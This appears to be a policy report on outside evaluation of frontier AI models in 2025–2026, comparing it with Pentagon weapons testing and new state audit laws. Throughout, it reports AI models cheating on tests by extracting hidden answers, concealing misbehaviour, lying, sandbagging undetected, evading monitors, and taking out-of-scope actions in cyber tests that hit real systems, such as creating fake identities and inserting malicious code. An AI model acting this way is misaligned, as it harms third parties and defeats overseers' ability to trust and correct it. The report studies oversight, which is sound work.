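The table covers seven cases from 2025 and 2026. In most of them, METR tested a model, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's risks.

| Model and evaluator | Test window | Version and access | Company control over publication | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (METR) | One week | Earlier version | Unknown | February 27, 2025, on release |
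| o3 and o4-mini (METR) | "Relatively short" | Version unknown; simple scaffolds | Unknown | April 16, 2025, on release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (METR) | Unknown | Model, its reasoning and OpenAI's assurances | OpenAI had to approve | November 19, 2025, on release |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (METR) | Unknown | Anthropic's risk report and some non-public evidence | Unknown | March 12, 2026, after release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (METR) | Unknown | Final version, "railfree" version and raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve | June 26, 2026, on limited release |
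| Claude Mythos 5 (UK AISI) | Unknown | Cyber safeguards off, internet on | Unknown | August 4, 2026, after release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (METR) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September 22, 2026; tested before release |

GPT-4.5 is the only model for which outside testers' access time is given in days. A lab could fill this gap if its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, gave the date when an evaluator first got access. Without such dates, outsiders can't tell whether the practice described in 2025 has ended.

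Access is better documented and has clearly improved in some cases. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says the team could not reliably judge the launched model without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning, which is extra training to bring out particular abilities. METR still had only an earlier version of GPT-4.5. By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version, apparently one with the usual safeguards removed. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, but did not report doing any fine-tuning.

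The timing for GPT-5.6 Sol was also fairly good. OpenAI first offered the model to a group of "trusted partners" on June 26, according to R&D World, and METR published its findings the same day. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers all three models in the family, on July 9. Anyone waiting for the wider launch had almost two weeks to read METR's findings.

OpenAI could have blocked the publication of some of those findings. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account of the evaluation. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal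 oversight.

Outside testers evaluate few of the models released, at least judging by METR's own list of evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports since March 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' involvement. Only two of the 15 reports date from 2026, although Anthropic and OpenAI released many more models that year. The list has no report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

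A model missing from METR's list may still have had outside testing, since labs also use other evaluators. METR also estimates the abilities of some models after release. Google and Meta do not appear among the partners for model evaluations, but they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used that exercise to assess the risks from AI agents that the four companies ran internally, rather than to test a particular model before its launch.

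### What extra effort reveals

An evaluator can underestimate a model by giving it too little computing power or a poor scaffold. For example, an early version of o3 scored 76% with limited computing power on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. When ARC Prize, which runs the test, lifted the limits, the same model scored 88%, failing half as many puzzles.

OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 differed from the version ARC Prize had tested in December, so the earlier result did not establish how well the public version would do. Military testers have the same problem when a drone receives new software before their results are ready.

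METR examined several sources of error in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software. The evaluation's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is METR's estimate of how long a skilled person would take. METR put this model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

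| Change to the evaluation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| OpenAI's own Codex scaffold | Under 1 hour |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counted as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |

The choice of scaffold made the largest difference. An evaluator with time to try only OpenAI's scaffold might have reported less than half the horizon, though this estimate is rough because METR could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR found the faulty tasks by reading through failed runs of an earlier version, which also takes time. Removing those tasks raised the older GPT-5's horizon by a similar proportion, so the comparison between the two models barely changed.

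In the same evaluation, METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, more than in any of its previous evaluations, but the gains were modest beyond five million. METR also concluded that none of the possible errors was large enough to change its judgement that the model posed a low risk. A short test can be adequate when a model is far below the level that would cause concern.

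That judgement also depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. For example, OpenAI said it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR's result is therefore partly the developer's assessment of its own model.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how the cheating was treated. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

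A few more weeks might have let METR close some of the loopholes and repeat the tasks, but would probably not have been enough to create and check a new set of tasks that take experts weeks. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but the test alone could no longer support that conclusion, which was based partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

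METR also tested mainly for capability and paid less attention to alignment, which is whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because a company that could catch these would probably catch something worse. METR said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less often, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Outside evaluators cannot determine whether it has by testing the finished model, however much time they have, because the answer depends on how the company trained and monitored it.

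### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR and other evaluators have therefore begun to examine companies' arguments about safety as well as their models. Anthropic sets out its arguments in periodic risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models it had on July 15, including an unreleased one, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

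In one section of the report, Anthropic argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It says the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The evidence against such hidden misalignment includes experience with earlier models, the way Anthropic trained the current ones and tests of their alignment. If a model did try to cause harm, Anthropic expects that monitoring and security would probably limit the damage.

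Three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. They could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusions, but had no independent evidence to check it against. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

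The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or on its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic's conclusion is therefore likely to become less secure as its models improve. A company can keep or strengthen good safeguards when it trains a more capable model, but it loses the protection of its models' limitations with each improvement.

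Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A lack of alarming incidents is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught any that occurred. If it catches half of serious incidents, for instance, there is a one-in-four chance that two separate incidents both go unnoticed.

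Anthropic acknowledges related problems among the report's limitations. Its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes. They may also recognise tests more often than it thinks, in which case good behaviour during a test would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Some kinds of misalignment may appear only in circumstances the tests do not include. Abilities or tendencies could also change suddenly as models grow, so experience with earlier models might be a poor guide to later ones.

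The review was useful because it gave outsiders a qualified opinion on evidence they could not see. But METR published it late, on October 20, more than three months after the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. An earlier review had a similar problem. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. That review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic had already given selected organisations the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

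### More access and more redactions

Anthropic changed its arrangements five days before the October review appeared. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and that the evaluators should have no equity in the company. The company reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that it can show the evidence to outsiders who then publish their conclusions.

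Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The first results came out on November 5. After seeing a private version of the risk report and extensive other data, METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This matters because a company that underestimates how close it is to a threshold may prepare too late for the next one.

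Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what had been redacted.

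The contrast with the October 20 review is awkward because METR could publish everything it had written when it had little access, but had to leave out much of its best evidence when it had a great deal. The second arrangement is still better, because a well-informed evaluator who can publish a conclusion without all the supporting evidence is more useful than one who shows all the reasoning about a document the company wrote. But the public then has to trust the evaluator more, which makes the evaluator's independence more important.

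Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

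These are serious weaknesses, but METR's findings suggest that it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in May, called another part of its case far from adequate in October and questioned its position on the warning threshold in November. METR also accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it model access and tokens. The criticism about authority is harder to answer, because a company that disliked these findings could decline to renew the arrangement.

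### The models that companies held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without asking for further directions.

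OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is strong evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release. OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement, and canceled it in a month when it had already launched several others. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the discovery of this behavior to internal testing, and neither account mentions an outside evaluator. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

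Outside testing could still have affected the decision indirectly. If OpenAI expected METR or AISI to find the same faults and publish them, it had another reason to act first. It had also just been through the Hugging Face hack and the scrutiny that followed. But no public evidence shows that this affected the decision.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for a different reason, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Two months later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

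It is unclear whether any outside evaluator influenced the restriction. METR's review in May did not cover Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in June, two months after the decision. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. These findings broadly support Anthropic's caution.

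Outside testing has had clearer effects after release. On August 4, 2026, AISI published a report on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched in June. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Across its tests, AISI recorded 19 such actions, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), they included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

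A fault that appears in a fifth of runs does not take long to find, because ten runs would reveal it at least once about 90% of the time. The test conditions mattered more than the length of the testing window, since a model without internet access could not have affected anyone outside. Making the test realistic put outsiders at risk, as it can in a live-fire exercise, and AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

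The finding also led Anthropic to investigate the runs itself and publish the results in October, alongside an independent report. But the model had been in use for about eight weeks when AISI's report appeared. The release safeguards were switched off for the test, so it could not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour and does not prove that Anthropic should have delayed the launch.

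An outside review helped uncover another incident almost by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real third-party systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

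Anthropic's staff found the fourth case themselves, when preparing records for METR made them look again at what they had. Outside review can have this benefit even after a model is released. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic identified it only months after that model's release.

Evaluators have also tested the companies' monitoring systems. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One or two people can evidently find serious weaknesses in three weeks if they have enough access. Finding a weakness in a monitoring system also stays useful for longer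 than a score for one model, because the company may use the same system for many models.

### The case for a short final window

The labs have a reasonable case that the last few weeks before a release are only a small part of testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied GPT-6 Astra, gives the most detailed version of it. The company used automated attackers to look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and repeated attacks that had worked on earlier models to check that they now failed. It also ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on internal coding work. Monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

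No outside team could do 54,000 tasks by hand in a week or even six months. As with weapon software, automation can make a short testing period acceptable for finding faults that a program can recognise. But people still have to decide what counts as an attack and what the monitor should flag.

Labs can also examine earlier versions first and compare each new model with them. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 shows no new worrying tendencies and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is sensible, since repeating every test for a less capable model would waste time that testers could spend on a more capable one.

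The comparison is only as reliable as the assessment of the earlier model, so testers who underestimated Fable 5 would probably underestimate Opus 5 too. Two models with similar overall ability can also differ in a specific dangerous capability or in how they behave under pressure. Access to an early version gives evaluators valuable time if the lab tells them what changed afterwards and lets them repeat the tests most likely to be affected.

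The third part of the case is monitoring after release. Millions of people will try things that no evaluator imagined, and more testing cannot solve that problem. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for trouble and change the safeguards within hours, whereas the Navy had to repair faulty radios ship by ship. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's public use that involves tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

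But OpenAI's own evidence shows that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it found this mostly by instructing the model to misbehave, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol without such instructions. Even so, a company that relies more on monitoring needs models that are easier to monitor.

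Monitoring also works best for harm that a company can reverse. The company can block a user who keeps asking for help with fraud, but it cannot undo a break-in at another company. It also loses control of a model once people can download the weights (the numbers that make it work) and run it themselves. A longer testing period before release is more useful in those cases.

METR agrees with the labs that testing before release is not enough to manage risk by itself. It has argued this since January 2025, on the grounds that a model can be dangerous while only the company is using it. Events in 2026 supported this argument. One of the two models that played a key role in the Hugging Face hack was unreleased, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's Model 2 was in internal use while METR was still reviewing the company from written reports.

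For such models, the relevant testing window ends when employees start using them, which may be long before the public does. An evaluator given a month before the public launch could still start too late. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, but its description of that evaluation does not mention any outside evaluator.

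## How far the military record applies to AI labs

The argument for extending the military record to AI models is that competition rewards whoever releases first, and that testing, which comes at the end of development, loses time when earlier work runs late. A tester without authority over the release cannot get that time back. If all of this is true of AI labs, outside testing will tend to be weakest when the companies are in the greatest hurry. That would not show that weaker testing leads to more harm, and the military record cannot settle whether it does.

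### Whether labs meet the same conditions

Armed forces compete with an enemy and can save soldiers' lives by fielding equipment early, whereas AI labs compete for customers. Reports in 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days suggest that commercial competition puts pressure on testers too. But OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that deceives its users is a poor product as well as a risk, so competition gives companies some reason to catch faults that customers would notice.

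Competition gives labs much less reason to look for faults that mainly hurt other people. Suppose another month of testing would cost a lab $100 million in lost sales and has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise do $3 billion of damage. The extra month prevents an expected $300 million of damage, so it is worthwhile for society as a whole. But if the lab would have to pay for only $500 million of the damage, the month saves the lab an expected $50 million, which is less than the lost sales, so the lab would do better to release the model.

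An army differs from an AI lab because its own soldiers suffer both from a faulty jammer and from any delay in getting one. This difference disappears for civilians, who can die from a drone's mistakes and gain nothing from its early arrival. Overall, though, labs probably have a stronger incentive than armies to release systems quickly despite faults that hurt outsiders.

There is less evidence that delays reduce the time left for testing. GAO found that major weapon programmes postponed initial operational tests after delays, but most of the troubled middle-tier programmes it described took more time, moved to another acquisition pathway or ended. For AI models, no public record compares the test time a lab planned with the time left before release, so the week METR had with GPT-4.5 may have been what was planned from the start.

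Labs can also move their dates more easily, since no law sets a five-year limit for a model and a company can postpone a launch it has not announced. They can let evaluators examine early versions, so testing does not have to come last. But a rival's launch can suddenly create a deadline, and the final training and safeguards, which testers most need to examine, still come late in development.

The military record most strongly supports the point about authority. When a programme needed the test office's approval, the office usually got its way, as it did in most of the ten disputes GAO studied. After the Air Force dropped the production decision for the newer Reaper, a failed test could not stop the aircraft. No decision has ever depended on outside evaluators of AI models, but a lab's own staff can stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The analogy is therefore strong for outside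 testers but weaker for testing as a whole.

### Faster repairs and far more use

A company that runs its own model can repair it within hours. It can also cheaply run 300 trials at once on identical copies, while an army needs aircraft, crews and good weather for 300 test missions. Heavy use begins on the day of release and soon exposes faults that a drone unit might take years to encounter.

Heavy use also multiplies the harm. Suppose a lab runs 54,000 trials, about as many simulated tasks as OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the lab can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than one in 18,000. If people then have 100 million conversations a day with the model, a failure rate at that limit would mean about 5,500 failures a day.

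The number of failures before a repair is the daily use times the failure rate times the days until the repair. If a drone fleet flies 30 missions a day, a fault that makes 2% of missions fail and takes 300 days to fix will cause 180 failures. If a model has 100 million conversations a day, a fault that affects one in a million and takes three days to fix will cause 300. The model's fault causes more failures even though it is 20,000 times rarer and is repaired 100 times faster. Most bad conversations matter much less than a failed combat mission, though. Fast repair also doesn't help once a lab has released a model's weights, because the owners of downloaded copies do not have to install a corrected version.

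Labs also lack an independent user who defines the mission. The test office could judge the Predator because the Air Force, rather than the manufacturer, had written down what the aircraft was for. People use a general-purpose model for tax returns, novels and software, and its maker decides which risks count and how much risk is acceptable.

Military requirements can change too. The Army lowered the Gray Eagle's reliability requirements after the drone failed to meet them, but it was going to use the drone itself, and the change appeared in a public report. A hospital or a bank can write requirements for its own use of a model and test the model against them, but no customer can do this for outsiders whom the model might harm.

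### What testers may see and stop

The test office approves test plans, can see the Pentagon's records and can send observers to tests. The U.S. Code also requires the President's budget to show the office's funding separately. The Director must invite the services to comment on the annual report and include their comments in an appendix, but can issue the report without any comments that are late. OpenAI, by contrast, had a legal right to block some of METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol.

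The recent rules for AI labs give outsiders much less.

| Arrangement | Start | Outside examiner | What outsiders may see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office | 1983 | Director and staff | All records the Director considers necessary | Operational tests without an approved plan; full-rate production before the Director's report |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | None required | Published safety framework; incident reports | Nothing before release |
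| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | None required | Developers' safety and incident reports | Operation without a disclosure statement |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Auditor hired by the company | Materials reasonably necessary for a compliance audit | Operation without a disclosure statement |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | Auditor hired by the company | No stated right of access | Nothing |

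California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state's Department of Financial Services.

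The original New York bill would have let the attorney general read a company's unredacted safety protocol. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final version instead has companies report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules, so it may later ask companies for more information.

New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. But the statement covers the company's identity, contacts and ownership, so a developer could meet this requirement even if its model were dangerous.

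Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and that its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the requirement "safety audits of frontier AI models", which makes the audits sound broader than they are.

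Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, an auditor checks whether a company has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model. The text also lets each company define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company could set them too high and still pass the audit.

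The auditor has fairly good access. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it may make the auditor read them on site and restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. But the company chooses the auditor and could choose a more agreeable one the next year.

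Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted version and explain the redactions. Under the engrossed text, state officials also receive a redacted copy. Cooley's summary of the enacted law mentions redactions only for the public version, so officials may see more than they would have under the engrossed text.

An annual audit is badly timed for any particular release. If a lab releases a model every two months, one audit covers six models, and the lab will have replaced most of them by the time the auditor reports. The audit could still improve the process behind later models. The penalties are small relative to revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the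 $500 million threshold.

The White House accord is closer to testing in its purpose but has less force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

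In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to check, which could let them influence the standards or leave them with little to audit.

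The accord is still more specific than the pledges seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that those pledges also included some third-party oversight, but that the companies did not say who would do it.

It remains unclear who will ensure the auditors are competent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair.

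California has begun to regulate AI auditors with two laws, described in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from conducting AI audits. The other requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditors. Virginia is studying whether to license AI auditors.

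The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on these measures, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on each audit. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But the fear of collapse did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving those books, which shows the weakness of relying on reputation.

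### Commercial models in military use

The two fields overlap when soldiers use models that AI labs built for the public. On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The strategy directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models can reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Suppliers' ability to meet this target is to be "a primary procurement criterion".

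The memo names no safety or operational test that a model must pass before adoption, though it does not oblige every unit to adopt every new model within 30 days. The only benchmarks it requires for choosing models concern "objectivity", meaning freedom from what Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth considers ideological tuning. After adoption, the office will judge success by how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. A classified annex covers other projects and may contain its own requirements.

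The memo calls for eliminating "blockers" to activities that include test and evaluation. This could mean that testers should get what they need faster, or that testing is itself an obstacle. The memo also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive the law on initial operational tests, but that law applies to major programmes and is unlikely to cover a subscription to a commercial model.

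The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems also leaves a gap here, because it excluded generative AI until test procedures matured. The test office could intervene, since its Director can designate a programme as major for testing purposes, but it would have to do so with about half the civilian posts it had before the 2025 cuts.

A 30-day target leaves little time for a separate military test. Suppose a lab releases a new model every 60 days, the forces adopt each one 30 days after release, and a 60-day military test begins on the day of release. The forces will then have used the model for 30 days before the results arrive, and will replace it 30 days later.

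Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is probably right for some uses. One of the memo's projects gives leading models to three million civilian and military staff, many of whom will use them for office work and can correct a bad draft. Waiting also has risks, because a newer model may be safer than the one it replaces, as GPT-6 Astra seemed to be in OpenAI's simulated tasks.

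The reasoning is much weaker for another project, which will develop AI agents to support battle decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Nobody can correct a strike afterwards. Usage figures would also be a poor warning, since officers may rely heavily on a fluent model that is often wrong. Figures on mission impact could be more informative if someone checks what happened. But the memo applies the same 30-day target at every level of command.

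Military use can also remove the advantages that make it safer for a lab to release models quickly. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the Pentagon planned to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. A lab probably cannot watch how people use its model on a classified network, or replace a faulty version there within hours.

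The conditions of use may also differ. The memo calls for models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts within 180 days. According to Defense One (2026), this would hold AI only to the legal standard that governs military force in general. A contract need not change the model, but if the military version has fewer safeguards than the public one, the lab's tests of the public version will be less informative about the military version.

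Unlike the public market, the Pentagon has a user who can define the mission. It could write down what a model must do for an intelligence analyst, how often it may be wrong and under what conditions, and have independent testers check the model against those requirements. The testers could then quickly repeat the same tests on new versions, which would fit a 30-day target much better than designing a new test for each release.

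### Three practices that labs could borrow

When labs release a model before outside testing is complete, they could have a report published on it, like the Pentagon's early fielding reports on weapons. The outside evaluator should write the report and publish it on the day of release, so that it does not come too late, as the Gray Eagle's did. From 2028, Illinois will require something similar, but written by the company. Large developers will have to summarise their own risk assessments at release and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

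The best objection is that nobody has defined when the testing of a model is complete. The law names the initial operational test, so anyone can tell whether the Army has fielded a drone before finishing that test. A lab could call a two-day test complete, or hire no evaluator and have nothing to report. Lawmakers could address the second problem by requiring a report on every model above a certain size, even if no outsider has tested it. Until there is a standard test, the report would also have to state how long the test lasted and what access the evaluator had, so that readers can judge whether the testing was enough.

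Publishing a list of what was and was not tested would take fewer resources. The Director's annual report must assess waivers of testing requirements and deviations from test plans, which helps Congress notice dropped tests. A lab and its evaluator could similarly agree on a plan before testing starts. Without a plan, the list of what was not tested would be endless. The system card would then record which tests they ran, on which version, from what date and with which safeguards, and which planned tests they left out.

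Security is the strongest objection to such a list. If a lab disclosed that nobody had tested a model's safeguards in Swahili, attackers would know where to start. The Pentagon gave a similar reason for taking its test reports off the web. But most of the list would be harmless, since knowing that an evaluator had the model for seven days does not help an attacker. Labs could publish those parts, show the sensitive gaps only to evaluators and regulators, and publicly explain what they had withheld, as Illinois will require for redactions.

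Involving testers from the start would lengthen the test window the most, because evaluators could study a model while the company was still training it. It may be the only way to test in time when employees use a model long before the public does. GAO recommends the same for weapons, and the METR team working inside Anthropic is an early trial of something similar for AI.

The best objection to involving testers early is the same for AI labs as for weapons, which is that testers could lose their independence. The U.S. Code guards against a related conflict by barring the Director from hiring an adviser to help evaluate a system if that adviser took part in developing, producing or testing it for a military service. The Director can make exceptions in writing, and the Pentagon's Inspector General reviews each one.

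Labs could follow this rule by using a separate team for the final judgement, if they could find enough evaluators. METR has six employees at Anthropic. Staffing teams of that size at all six companies in the White House accord would take 36 people, and adding separate teams for the final judgements would double that to 72. If labs cannot find that many qualified people, they may have to choose between testers who know a model well and testers who had no part in shaping it.
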